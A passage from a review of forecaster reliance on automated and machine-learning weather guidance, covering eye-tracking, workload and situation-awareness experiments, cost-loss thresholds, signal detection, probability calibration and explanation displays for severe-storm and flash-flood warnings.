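Errors of omission seem to be the greater risk for warning forecasters, especially on busy nights with storms that guidance rates low. This is an inference from how forecasters' work differs from the experiments. Most of the medical figures concern people who had the relevant image in front of them and a suggestion to accept or reject, so they are a better guide to errors of commission.

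Investigating missed or late warnings one at a time would not easily show whether forecasters have automation bias. Before attributing the late warning for the December 2022 tornado near Dallas to automation bias, for example, an investigator would have to establish what the guidance showed at the time, whether the forecaster looked at it, and what they would have done without it. The forecaster may not be able to answer the last question accurately once they know how the storm turned out. An investigation that begins with a missed tornado also leaves out the times when forecasters followed the same guidance and it was right.

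## Workload and eye-tracking experiments at the warning desk

An eye tracker can settle one of that investigator's questions, because it records whether the forecaster looked at the guidance. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tested warning forecasters with eye trackers, workload questionnaires and quizzes about the storms they were watching. The results bear on whether guidance frees a forecaster's attention or takes it, a point on which the three views differ.

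Supporters of shared control and of a machine default both expect machine-learning guidance to free forecasters' attention for the dangerous storm. Supporters of forecaster-led warning fear that every new product will distract forecasters when they need to watch the velocity data. Both can happen in one shift. Guidance might save a minute on each of ten ordinary storms, then take up five extra minutes on the one it gets wrong.

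### How to measure attention, workload and awareness

The eyes move in quick jumps (saccades) and rest on one point between them (a fixation), generally for about a quarter of a second. People take in very little during a saccade and see fine detail only within about two degrees of the point they are looking at. An eye tracker mounted under the monitor shines infrared light at the eyes, films the reflections and calculates where on the screen each fixation falls.

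Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the reflectivity panel, the velocity panel and the window for writing warnings. They count the fixations in each area and measure how long they last. Many fixations suggest that an area is important or eye-catching. Long fixations suggest that it is either absorbing or hard to understand, but the eye-tracking data don't show which. The scan path is the order of the fixations, and it can differ between forecasters whose fixation counts are the same. Two forecasters might each look 100 times at reflectivity and 50 times at velocity, but one might switch between them constantly while the other finishes with reflectivity before looking at velocity.

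Interpreting eye-tracking data relies on the assumption that people are thinking about what they are looking at. In the doctoral dissertation *Forecaster Warning Decision Making with Rapidly-Updating Radar Data*, Wilson (2017) describes this assumption as well supported but imperfect. Attention moves to a new spot about a quarter of a second before the eyes do, and people can keep thinking about something after they look away. For example, a forecaster may look at reflectivity while wondering whether the rotation they saw a minute ago was real.

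The most popular measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a low score means they did well. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of the six and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight. These are invented answers from one forecaster:

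| | Rating | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 |

The weighted score is 64, but the plain average of the six ratings is 50. Some researchers use the weights and others don't, which makes scores hard to compare across studies. Wilson also notes that nobody has defined the score at which workload becomes too high. A lower score isn't always better, because people with too little to do become less alert. Software that takes over most of a forecaster's work could therefore leave them slow to notice when it fails.

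Researchers often test situation awareness with freeze probes. They stop the simulation, take away the display and ask questions at three levels. A forecaster might have to recall a rainfall value (perceiving), mark the areas on a blank map where conditions favour flash flooding now (understanding), and mark where they expect flooding in the next two hours (projecting). They then score the answers against what happened. The method interrupts the work, and because it tests memory, a forecaster who has forgotten a number but knows where to find it gets no credit.

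### Radar updates every minute

The largest set of workload and gaze experiments on warning forecasters involved faster radar rather than guidance. The National Severe Storms Laboratory in Oklahoma had a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish. It could scan a quarter of the sky in about a minute, while ordinary weather radar takes four to six minutes for a full scan. The experiments are relevant here because they show what happens when forecasters suddenly get several times as much information in the same time.

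The series began in 2010 with an experiment on six pairs of forecasters. In 2012, 12 forecasters worked alone with one-minute updates and gave a median of 20 minutes' notice of weak tornadoes, while their own offices averaged seven. That experiment had no comparison group with slower updates, so some of the difference may come from working a small area in a quiet room. In 2013, six forecasters with one-minute updates gave a median lead time of 21.5 minutes for hail and wind, and a comparison group of six with five-minute updates gave 17.3.

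*Forecaster Performance and Workload* describes a 2015 experiment in which Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues recruited 30 forecasters from 25 offices on the Great Plains, with between one and 27 years' experience. Each forecaster worked alone through nine displaced real-time cases, three with tornadoes, three with severe hail or wind, and three intended to be harmless or at least free of tornadoes. The forecasters were split into three groups of ten. Everyone used one-minute, two-minute and five-minute updates, each in different cases, and could see only basic radar products.

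| | Every minute | Every two minutes | Every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, all events | 17 min | 14.5 min | 13.6 min |
| Median lead time, first event in a case, two cases excluded | 14.5 min | 10.5 min | 5.5 min |
| Tornadoes detected | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| Tornado false alarm ratio | 29% | 45% | 44% |
| Hail and wind detected | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| Hail and wind false alarm ratio | 37% | 37% | 36% |

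Across all events, the differences in lead time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The nine-minute gain for the first event in a case was statistically significant, but Wilson and colleagues calculated it after leaving out two cases in which they had already seen that update speed made little difference. Leaving them out makes the gain look bigger and more certain than it was. It still makes sense to examine the first event, because forecasters with any radar know to warn on a storm once it has produced hail or a tornado.

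The benefit of faster radar updates depended on the storm. In a cluster of supercells that produced a weak tornado, eight of the ten forecasters with one-minute updates warned in time, compared with six of those with two-minute updates and one of those with five-minute updates. In a supercell that produced no tornado, five forecasters with five-minute updates issued tornado warnings, compared with only one with one-minute updates. But faster data made almost no difference when a squall line produced a tornado that lasted one minute. Only five of the 30 forecasters issued a tornado warning beforehand, and two of those warnings turned out to be wrong. Some forecasters say they wait for a report before warning on such lines because so many of the radar signatures aren't followed by a tornado, so more information does little to change their decisions.

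After each case, the forecasters watched a recording of their screen and rated their workload for each five-minute interval from 1 ("underutilized") to 5 ("excessive"). The median rating was 2 ("relaxed") or 3 ("comfortable") in every case at every data speed. In the cases without tornadoes, the median was always 2 with the slowest data and was 3 in half the cases with the fastest. In the tornado cases, it was 3 at every speed.

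The high workload ratings are more useful than the averages, which can hide the few minutes that matter most at a warning desk. Forecasters gave 183 ratings of 4 or 5, out of roughly 2,000 estimated from the length of the cases, and gave about twice as many with one-minute updates as with either slower speed. Only 26 of the ratings were 5s. Sixteen of those came with one-minute updates, although three of the 16 were from one forecaster who needed the toilet. Seven came with five-minute updates, and five of those were due to faulty software.

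Forecasters most often attributed high workload ratings to the storms themselves, followed by issuing warnings. In the hail and wind cases, the main complaint was the speed of the data, mostly in one case where a new scan arrived every 32 to 40 seconds. Forecasters said they couldn't look closely at one scan before the next came in, and had trouble following how the storm was changing. Few complained about two-minute updates. A service that introduces a nowcast with a new run every few minutes might therefore benefit from letting forecasters choose how often the display refreshes.

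The ratings probably understate the workload at the worst moments. Forecasters missed 24 ratings, more than half of them in the tornado cases, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that the heavier demands of those cases may be the reason. The simulations also left out much of a real shift, including colleagues, phone calls and most of the products a forecaster would normally have to check.

### Where the forecasters looked

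*Comparing Forecaster Eye Movements during the Warning Decision Process*, by Wilson, Heinselman and Kang, describes an eye-tracking experiment with the same 30 forecasters. Each worked one hour of storms from July 2014, with half the forecasters receiving one-minute updates and half receiving five-minute updates. The screen showed reflectivity on one side and velocity on the other, with controls and a warning window. Six recordings were too poor to use, which left 12 people in each group. Of the two storms in range, one produced reported hail and wind, while the other looked more impressive on radar but produced no reports. All 24 forecasters whose data were analysed warned on both storms.

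Faster updates hardly changed where forecasters looked. In the first five minutes, forecasters with slow updates averaged 401 fixations on reflectivity and 128 on velocity, and those with fast updates averaged 377 and 119. The counts were also generally similar later in the hour. The main exception was the two minutes before the second warning on the storm with the reported hail, when forecasters with fast updates averaged 62 fixations on the warning window and 33 on velocity, compared with 27 and 48 for those with slow updates. Four of the forecasters with fast updates were cancelling, updating or adding other warnings at the time.

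The faster data may have taken more effort to read. In an early analysis, *Eye-Tracking Applications to Assess Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data*, Bowden, Heinselman and Kang found that the median fixation on velocity was longer for the one-minute group in every five-minute period, although the difference over the whole hour was not significant. The later paper found a significant difference before that same second warning, when fixations on velocity averaged 452 milliseconds with fast updates and 372 with slow ones. With so many stages, panels and measures to compare, one such result could be due to chance.

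The researchers think their choice of storms explains much of this. Forecasters expected mainly hail, which shows up in reflectivity, and nothing happened during the hour to change their minds. A storm that switched from hail to rotation might have made the two groups differ more.

Scan paths differed between the groups, mostly because of individual habits. The researchers compared each forecaster's path with every other path in the same group, looking at shape, direction, length of jumps, position and duration of fixations. One forecaster had an unusual path because he clicked on icons where everyone else used the keyboard. Another looked only at reflectivity because he wanted to find hail aloft. Two struggled with the warning software, one of them because the polygon "kept snapping around". A group of 12 people has 66 pairs, and each person is in 11 of them, so one or two unusual people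 can produce a statistically significant difference between groups.

Anyone who tests a nowcast this way should expect the same problem. If only one group has the nowcast, differences in forecasters' habits could easily hide its effect on gaze. It would be better to have each forecaster work some storms with the nowcast and others without it.

### Machine-drawn outlines for flash floods

Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) used that design with automated guidance in *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*. They recruited 18 forecasters from local offices, river forecast centres and other National Weather Service centres, with an average of 19 years in forecasting. Each worked three flash-flood cases from 2015, in New Jersey, southern Indiana and northern Kentucky. The cases came in two parts, and machine-drawn risk outlines were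 available in only one.

The screen had four panels. One showed radar reflectivity, and another showed the ratio of estimated rainfall to flash flood guidance, where a value above 1 means small streams may be full to their banks. The other two showed experimental products that few of the forecasters knew well: average recurrence interval, which expresses in years how rare the rainfall is, and unit streamflow, which simulates how much water is running off each square kilometre.

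The software simply drew a white outline on the streamflow panel wherever the rainfall ratio reached 1 across at least ten square kilometres, so that forecasters could see whether the two products showed risk in the same places. The forecasters had up to seven minutes to study each part of a case. Then the researchers removed the display and asked them about past, present and expected conditions, mostly by having them click on a blank map.

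The outlines made no measurable difference to situation awareness. The average score was 0.34 with them and 0.33 without (p = 0.83), and there was no significant difference at any of the three levels. Given the spread of the scores, the true effect could still be about 0.05 in either direction, which is about 15% of the average score. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit or harm, but not a modest one.

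The outlines attracted attention, and the average number of fixations on a panel rose from 123 to 148 when they were available. Forecasters spent the least time on the streamflow panel when it had no outlines, and more time on it when it had them. Their total viewing time did not change significantly (p = 0.12).

The experiment was a poor test of whether guidance can help, although supporters of forecaster-led warning would predict its result, since the outlines took some attention and brought no measurable benefit. The outlines added no new information, because the ratio panel already coloured the same areas as high-risk. They showed current conditions and predicted nothing, so they could hardly have improved answers about the next two hours. Each outline was also visible only at the moment it referred to. The researchers had told the forecasters to treat the outlines as support and not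 as a definitive prediction, which may have kept them from relying on the outlines too much, or at all. Argyle and colleagues say they did not set out to test how effective the system was.

A learned nowcast would differ on nearly all these points. It would show forecasters rain that has not fallen yet, and if it were more accurate than what they already expected, their projections should improve. It could also do more harm, because forecasters can check a threshold rule against the panel it came from, but nothing on the screen lets them check a predicted storm.

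Forecasters looked at the radar longest, for an average of 65 seconds per session, compared with 53 for streamflow, 44 for the ratio and 43 for recurrence interval. The difference between radar and streamflow was not significant. The radar panel updated more often than the others, and movement attracts the eye, but familiarity also played a part. Some forecasters said in interviews afterwards that they had used the radar to judge the products they didn't know. This takes little effort and helps forecasters learn how far to trust new guidance. It would work for a nowcast if the display put the nowcast's earlier predictions next to the radar images that followed.

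Argyle and colleagues also looked for changes in how often forecasters moved between panels. With the outlines available, forecasters compared radar with the rainfall ratio a little less and with recurrence interval a little more. The paper reports no significant difference (p = 1.00), but the test it describes seems unable to detect one. The test compares the average share of movements across the six possible pairs of panels, and that average is always about 17% because the six shares add up to 100%. It is therefore still unclear whether the outlines altered the scan path.

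A secondary aim was to test how well gaze could predict the quiz scores, since a good gaze measure would let researchers assess awareness without interrupting anyone. Forecasters who looked at the recurrence-interval panel for longer scored higher, by about 0.02 for every ten extra seconds. Viewing time, the case and the number of fixations on radar together explained 28% of the variation in scores. Much of that came from the case, since scores were much higher for the New Jersey case than for the others. The researchers also used a procedure to select the best predictors from a longer list, which tends to make the result look stronger than it is. The link doesn't show that looking at the panel made anyone more aware, because forecasters who already understood the situation may have looked longer because they knew how to use an unfamiliar map.

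### Workload in the PHI trials

The trials of probabilistic hazard information address this report's question more directly, because forecasters could delegate work to automated guidance. In 2016, for *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, James, Ling and colleagues had the nine forecasters fill in the NASA questionnaire after each session. The software supplied first guesses for hail and wind from the early, statistical ProbSevere, and for lightning from a random forest, a machine-learning model trained on radar, lightning and atmospheric data. It supplied none for tornadoes. Three forecasters worked each case together, each handling one hazard, and swapped roles from day to day.

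The plain average of the six ratings was 49.9, and the paper's abstract gives an overall score of 46.6. James and colleagues compare this with a similar typical score from an analysis of 237 publications. Ratings were highest for mental demand (65) and effort (63), and fairly low for frustration (39). Forecasters mostly thought they had done well.

Workload was higher for tornadoes (58) than for lightning (47) or hail and wind (44). The scores for the three archived cases suggest that the automation did not cause this difference of 11 to 14 points.

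| | Large supercells with tornadoes | Merging supercells with tornadoes | Scattered short-lived storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado (no first guess) | 72 | 62 | 40 |
| Hail and wind (first guess) | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| Lightning (first guess) | 58 | 44 | 39 |

When the tornado threat was minor, the forecaster working without automation had less work than the one using it for hail and wind. The weather seems to have affected workload more than the automation did. Each figure averages only about three people's ratings, which varied widely, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

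The forecasters' comments are more informative because they describe how the guidance both saved and created work. One said the automatic outlines "helped save time and thought" by pointing out areas of concern and getting the storms' motion about right. During the scattered storms, forecasters could scan the map for jumps in probability and go straight to those storms. But the same short-lived storms often disrupted the tracking. A forecaster who took over an outline had to maintain it for as long as it existed, because the 2016 software could not return it to automatic control. Many complaints were about the test itself. Forecasters had to find the same storm on two unconnected screens, and they were learning to express a threat as a curve of probabilities over time.

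None of the hail and wind sessions ran without automation, so the 2016 ratings do not measure how much work it saved. Argyle and colleagues cite the 2014 trial as evidence that an early version of the automation did not significantly reduce workload, but Karstens and colleagues, in their own summary of that trial, call the automated guidance "helpful in combating potential workload issues". Both could be true, because the six forecasters may well have found the guidance useful even if their ratings did not fall enough to stand out from the differences between forecasters.

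Workload ratings may also not fall even when guidance works, because forecasters who save five minutes on routine storms will probably spend them on the dangerous one and finish the shift just as tired. To detect this saving, researchers could measure spare attention directly. Wilson describes a method from driving research in which a small light flashes at the edge of a person's vision and they press a button whenever they notice it. Drivers with no spare attention miss more flashes. The extra task might distract forecasters at a warning desk, but it would be harmless in a testbed with a replayed storm.

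### Looking at guidance and relying on it

If a forecaster never looks at the nowcast panel before issuing a warning, the nowcast is very unlikely to have influenced the warning, unless a colleague mentioned it or the forecaster noticed a flash of colour in their peripheral vision. But looking at the panel does not show that the nowcast influenced the warning, because people also look at advice they are about to reject, as the intensive-care doctors did with the unsafe doses.

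A scan path may reveal little about what a forecaster believes. Two forecasters in the 2015 experiment both doubted that a storm was severe, and both reluctantly issued a second warning on it after hail reports came in. One moved between the radar and the warning window once, while the other kept going back to the radar to check the strength of the storm's core. Wilson and colleagues could explain the difference only because each forecaster had talked through a recording of the session afterwards.

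The recordings were also necessary because forecasters constantly flicked through times and heights. The tracker could show that someone was looking at the velocity panel, but not whether they were looking at winds near the ground or at the top of the storm. Tracking attention to ProbSevere would be harder, because its contours are drawn around storms on the radar image itself. The tracker in these experiments could be off by about four millimetres, so a fixation that close to a contour might be on the contour or on the storm inside it. A nowcast shown in its own panel would be much easier to study.

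Eye tracking may be most useful for studying errors of omission. Researchers could give forecasters a replay of a busy evening that included a shallow, rotating storm, and show half of them a low ProbSevere value for it. They could then measure how long each forecaster went without looking at that storm's velocity data. The eye-tracking software would have to follow the storm as the forecaster zoomed and moved the map, which fixed areas of interest can't do. If the forecasters who saw the low value went much longer than the others without looking, the guidance would have drawn their attention away from a danger, even if a spotter's report led them to warn in time.

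## Displaying probabilities, confidence and explanations

Developers could show forecasters more than a probability for each storm, such as how often the model has been right about similar storms or which measurements raised the probability. This is meant to help forecasters judge when to rely on the model. But a display can also make them issue more or fewer warnings overall, and the extra hits or avoided false alarms can look like better judgement.

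### When a probability justifies a warning

A flash-flood warning has a cost, C, because roads close and people leave work. If a flood comes, the warning avoids a loss, L. When the probability of a flood is p, the warning avoids an average loss of p × L, so it is worth issuing if p × L is greater than C. This gives the cost-loss rule, which is to warn when p is greater than C/L.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning model for longer-range forecasts, traces the rule to work published in 1952 and 1977. It gives typical severe-weather ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2, so forecasters should often warn at probabilities that most people would call low. The ratio also differs between users. A hospital might act on a 2% chance of flooding and a shop on 20%, but a yes-or-no warning has to use one threshold for both. This is one of the better arguments for giving the public probabilities, as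 PHI would.

Suppose a warning costs 1 and avoids a loss of 10, so the threshold for warning is a 10% probability. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 storms and a nowcast that is overconfident in the usual way, with its low probabilities too low and its high ones too high.

| Storms | True chance of a flood | Nowcast shows | Floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 0% | 12 |
| 200 | 15% | 5% | 30 |
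| 150 | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| 50 | 80% | 95% | 40 |

A forecaster who knew the true chances would warn on 400 storms, at a cost of 400, and miss 12 floods, at a cost of 120, for a total of 520. A forecaster who takes the nowcast "at face value", as *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) puts it, would warn on only 200 storms and miss 42 floods, for a total of 620. All of the extra cost comes from the 200 storms that the nowcast puts at 5%. Showing 95% instead of 80% does no harm here, because the forecaster would warn either way, so correcting only the high probabilities would make the display more accurate without improving any decisions.

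Relative economic value converts such totals to a scale on which 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than the best fixed policy. Here the best fixed policy is to warn every time, which costs 1,000. A perfect forecast would cost 157, one warning for each flood. The true chances therefore score (1,000 − 520) / (1,000 − 157), or 0.57, and the overconfident nowcast scores 0.45. But a forecaster who knew how the nowcast's probabilities were skewed, and warned whenever they exceeded 3%, would also score 0.57.

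Published scores can hide this difference. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that predicts radar images up to six hours ahead. In US tests of heavy rain four and six hours ahead, the model had positive economic value for users with a broad range of cost-loss ratios, while its rivals had a value close to zero. The calculation uses whichever probability threshold gives each forecast its best value, so it doesn't penalise miscalibration. Forecasters would get that value only if they knew which threshold to use. The test ensembles had only four runs, so their raw probabilities could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. A forecaster with a 10% threshold would have to warn whenever at least one run showed heavy rain.

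Developers can correct probabilities before forecasters see them, but not every correction works. Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) found in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting* that their neural network overstated the chance of rain at every lead time. This fault differs from the one in the table and leads to unnecessary warnings, for example when the nowcast shows 12% and the true chance is 7%. Scaling every prediction by the same factor didn't help. Calibration error fell by 23.5% with a method that first looked for likely mistakes and then made only those predictions less confident. The network's top category was 10 millimetres an hour or more, so the result provides little evidence about the violent downpours that cause most flash floods.

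### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish danger from safety and how readily they raise the alarm. Suppose a forecaster sums up the evidence about each storm as a single number. Dangerous storms tend to have higher numbers than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is the number above which the forecaster warns.

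Suppose harmless storms average 0 and dangerous ones average 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 1. A forecaster with a criterion of 0.5 catches 69% of the dangerous storms and wrongly warns on 31% of the harmless ones. Lowering the criterion to 0 raises these figures to 84% and 50%, but the forecaster is no better at telling the two kinds of storm apart. To catch 84% of dangerous storms while warning on only 31% of harmless ones, the forecaster would need a d′ of 1.5, which takes better information or a better reading of it.

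The false alarm rate is the percentage of harmless storms that get a warning. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio used to score warnings.

The overconfident nowcast in the table ranks the storms in the right order, so its sensitivity is fine, but it misleads forecasters about where to set the criterion. A display can raise sensitivity by showing something new about a storm, whereas brighter colours may only lower the criterion.

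### Two ways to draw the same flood map

In a 2013 testbed, forecasters thought they were issuing more false alarms than usual and blamed the national map from FLASH, a set of tools that feeds radar rainfall estimates into models of how water runs off the land. FLASH calculates how rare the flooding in each square kilometre would be, as the average number of years between floods of that size. An ordinary screen can't show every square in the country at once, so each pixel on the map took the colour of the square with the rarest flooding inside it.

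Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Display Design on Signal Detection in Flash Flood Forecasting*, compared this map with one that showed the average of the squares. They recruited 30 students and postdoctoral researchers with some training in meteorology, rather than working forecasters. One group saw the maximum and the other saw the average. For each of 40 real floods from 2013, participants said whether they would expect at least $500,000 of damage, which half of the floods had caused. They then judged a zoomed-in map of the same flood, identical for both groups.

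| | Map of the maximum | Map of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Severe floods judged severe | 81% | 57% |
| Lesser floods judged severe | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), although groups this small could hide a modest real difference. The differences in the other two rows were far too large to be due to chance. So the choice of map changed how readily people expected a severe flood, with no sign that it changed how well they could recognise one.

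Argyle and colleagues recommended the maximum because missing a flash flood can be deadly, but whether it is better than the average depends on how common severe floods are. Half of the 40 floods in the experiment were severe. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the errors total 48 with the maximum and 91 with the average. If only 5% of floods were severe and people kept the same hit and false alarm rates, the errors over 1,000 floods would total 570 with the maximum and about 450 with the average. The two break even when about 9% of floods are severe. In practice, people would probably become more cautious about raising alarms if most of their alarms proved false.

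A better argument for the maximum is that forecasters use a national map to decide where to zoom in. A false alarm at that stage takes only a quick look to dismiss, while a miss may mean that nobody looks at all. The participants had to open the local map every time, and they often changed their minds when a flood that looked minor on the national map of averages turned out to have an intense core. A forecaster with other storms to watch might never have opened the local map.

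The experiment couldn't test whether participants relied on the model appropriately, because the researchers tried to leave out floods that FLASH had simulated badly, so participants had few model errors to catch. Property damage is also an awkward measure of severity, since the same amount of water does far more damage in a city than in a field, and some participants asked whether any large towns were nearby.

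Anyone who displays an ensemble nowcast must choose how to show its runs. For a forecast of the July 2025 floods near Beijing, Wang and colleagues show both the individual runs and the part of the prediction that all the runs share. Six hours ahead, the shared part was only a faint patch, but individual runs still produced intense rain in various places. A forecaster who saw only the shared part might stop watching the area, while one who saw only the highest rainfall from any run at each point might expect intense rain in all of those places. A map of the percentage of runs with heavy rain at each point would represent the ensemble better, though with four runs the percentages would be crude.

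### When forecasters chose the threshold

In the 2016 PHI trial run by Karstens and colleagues, software drew a plume ahead of each storm, with the highest probabilities along the middle of the storm's path and lower ones toward the edges. Forecasters then chose a probability threshold for each warning, and the software drew the warning polygon around every place where the probability exceeded that threshold.

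The probability thresholds that forecasters chose varied widely for both tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, and the median fell as each week went on. High thresholds could leave people near the storm without a warning. In one example, the storm's forecast probability was above 80% only between 25 and 50 minutes after the forecaster issued the forecast. With an 80% threshold, the warning polygon was a small patch well ahead of the storm and took effect several minutes after issue. A 40% threshold produced a polygon almost as large as the whole plume.

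The forecasters were probably not applying the cost-loss rule, under which an 80% threshold would imply, implausibly, that a warning costs four-fifths as much as the loss it avoids. Their number described the storm as a whole, and the software spread it across the map with a fixed bell-shaped formula, so the value at a particular farm was not a tested estimate of the risk there. The number could also be ambiguous. A forecaster who was 90% sure that a storm deserved only an advisory might attach 90% to the advisory, and an emergency manager could read that as a 90% chance of severe weather.

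Some participants thought the threshold should be lower on the day of a major outbreak. Under the cost-loss rule, this is justified if the storms are likely to be more violent, because a warning then avoids a greater loss. A higher chance of severe storms that day isn't reason enough alone, since the probability should already reflect it.

For 2017 the team dropped the task. Every warning covered the whole plume out to its faint outer edge, and the colours inside showed where the forecaster was relatively more confident. This made the polygons sensible again, but a warning's boundary no longer corresponded to any particular level of risk. Forecasters seem to enjoy expressing uncertainty, but seem less ready to do it accurately. NSSL's *The 2014 Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS) HWT-Hydro Testbed Experiment* (2015) reports that 17 forecasters liked attaching probabilities to flash-flood watches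 and warnings, but that the reliability of those probabilities needed work.

### Machine-learning probabilities in the Warn-on-Forecast System

The clearest evidence that machine-learning probabilities can improve people's forecasts comes from a five-week online test in May and June 2022. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, in which two groups forecast the same weather each day. Both groups could use all the standard products of WoFS, the ensemble of physical models. One group also had WoFS-ML-Severe, which uses logistic regression and random forests, both fairly simple kinds of model, to turn WoFS output into probabilities of tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind.

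The guidance appeared as patches on a map. Each patch covered the places where the WoFS runs predicted a particular storm would be over a 30-minute period, and its colour showed the chance that the storm would produce the hazard. Participants worked in groups of two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers and model developers. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, and participants moved between groups during their week. They drew maps of the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods that afternoon. These maps were outlooks for up to about three hours ahead, so participants did not have to decide whether to issue warnings.

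The National Weather Service forecasters did better with the guidance. Their hail and wind maps improved by 20% to 25% on a score that combines hits, misses and false alarms across all probability levels. Their tornado maps improved by more than 50%, but there were too few tornadoes for this to be strong evidence. Their probabilities were also the best calibrated for all three hazards. On 3 May, the guidance highlighted northwest Ohio, where the ordinary WoFS products showed only weak winds. Forecasters who had the guidance included the area in their maps, and reports of damaging wind followed. On 26 May, the maps drawn without the guidance covered six times as much ground, much of it unnecessarily.

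The next day, participants rated the maps from 1 to 5 against storm reports and radar. For all three hazards, they rated the maps that the Weather Service forecasters had drawn with the guidance significantly higher, though some of the raters had helped draw those maps. Participants most often called the guidance itself "very useful" for wind and hail and "somewhat useful" for tornadoes.

People with the guidance made better forecasts, but the two groups were about equally confident in their maps. Flora and colleagues had expected people with the guidance to look at fewer products, because it condenses many WoFS fields into one number. Instead, they reported looking at more, so the guidance apparently didn't reduce their work. They may have been checking whether a surprising patch made sense. That would be a good way to use guidance, but the extra checking may account for part of the improvement,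 which makes the result harder to interpret.

The test provides limited evidence about reliance. Only an honour system kept the group without the guidance from opening it on the shared website, and people who volunteer for such experiments tend to like new tools. More importantly, the main comparison was between forecasters with and without the guidance, so it can't show whether those who had it did better than the models alone. They may have judged well when to follow it, or they may have followed it nearly everywhere and benefited because it was usually good. Flora and colleagues raise the possibility that some participants trusted it too much. There was little sign that the guidance made forecasts worse, though, since forecasters without it also did badly on the days when those with it did.

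Forecasters could also click on a storm for an explanation, which showed five of the model's inputs and where the storm's values fell among those of past storms that had produced the hazard. They could see, for instance, whether a storm's predicted winds were typical of storms that had caused damage. But the display used the same five inputs for every storm, so it didn't show which inputs had produced a particular storm's probability, and an input that lowered the probability might not be among the five. When asked, more participants preferred inputs chosen for each storm than preferred a fixed set.

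Most participants found the explanations at least somewhat useful, and some said that seeing the inputs made them more confident. But many barely used the explanations, either because they weren't familiar with them or because it wasn't clear how to change a forecast in response. Others found that the explanations gave them more to look at when they already had too much.

### An interface built on forecasters' requests

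Before designing the display, developers in South Korea asked forecasters what they wanted explained. Kim and colleagues held 16 online meetings with the country's meteorological research institute and three sessions with outside experts between April 2022 and April 2023. The model, a U-Net, used radar images to predict no rain, light rain or heavy rain one to six hours ahead. Forecasters wanted to know how it performed in different types of rain, why it predicted that rain would grow or fade, and how far to trust it at each place on the map.

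To meet the first request, the developers trained a second network to recognise five types of rainy weather, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm. The display then shows how well the rain model has performed in weather of that type. Of the three explanations, this is probably the most useful for helping forecasters rely on the model appropriately, because they can see in advance when it tends to fail. But it needs many past cases, and the developers had only 53 examples of isolated thunderstorms, some of which they had to set aside for testing.

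To explain a prediction, the display lays a heat map over the radar image, marking the areas that most influenced the model. The developers compared several ways of making these maps by deleting the most strongly marked areas and measuring how quickly the forecast got worse. They chose the method that did best, so its maps reflect what the model uses. But the maps weren't always informative. In one monsoon case, the heat map highlighted the edge of the radar's coverage, probably because the rain was moving in from beyond it. Forecasters had hoped to find early signs of new storms, but the model received no wind or humidity data, so the maps couldn't show the atmospheric conditions behind a storm's growth.

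The developers adjusted the model's probabilities separately at each map point, using a method called local temperature scaling. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 32 percentage points to 0.3 for forecasts six hours ahead, but was still 17 points for those four hours ahead. This unevenness may partly reflect the small random samples of map points used to calculate the results. When Kurki and colleagues tried a version of the same method on their US nowcast, it made calibration slightly worse.

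The two teams also measured calibration differently. The Korean team checked only the probability the model gave to the most likely category. If the model gives light rain an 85% chance, their measure checks whether light rain follows about 85% of such predictions, but not how the other 15% is divided between no rain and heavy rain. A forecaster who warns when the chance of heavy rain reaches 10% needs to know whether that chance is 3% or 12%. Kurki and colleagues therefore measured calibration at a series of rainfall thresholds, which is closer to what a warning forecaster needs.

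Kim and colleagues asked four forecasters from the Korea Meteorological Administration to try three clickable prototypes and rate them on five-point scales. The forecasters trusted the predictions more in the two versions with explanations. However, they found the heat maps hard to understand, and thought they would be unlikely to use either the heat maps or the confidence display at work, because forecasters often have to decide quickly. Kim and colleagues write that the explanations increased "decision utility" as well as trust, but they didn't test any decisions. Ratings from four people can help developers improve a prototype, but can't show whether it would help a forecaster reject a bad nowcast.

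### Do explanations help people to spot errors?

Explanations can also make people too trusting, and novices may be most at risk. Flora and colleagues cite research in which novices were more likely than experts to over-trust a machine-learning system, while advanced users benefited more from explanations. They also cite a research programme in which explanations added to people's mental load and were not always helpful, though they did help when the system was wrong or the case was unusual. Forecasters most need help in those cases, so an explanation that opens only on request may be better than one that is always on the screen.

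In another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, people saw a model's confidence in each prediction, an explanation of it, or neither. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), showing the model's confidence helped people match their trust to its accuracy, but was not enough on its own to improve their joint decisions with the model. The explanations had no noticeable effect on that match. One reason confidence may not be enough is that a person can improve on the model only with information it lacks, such as a spotter's latest report.

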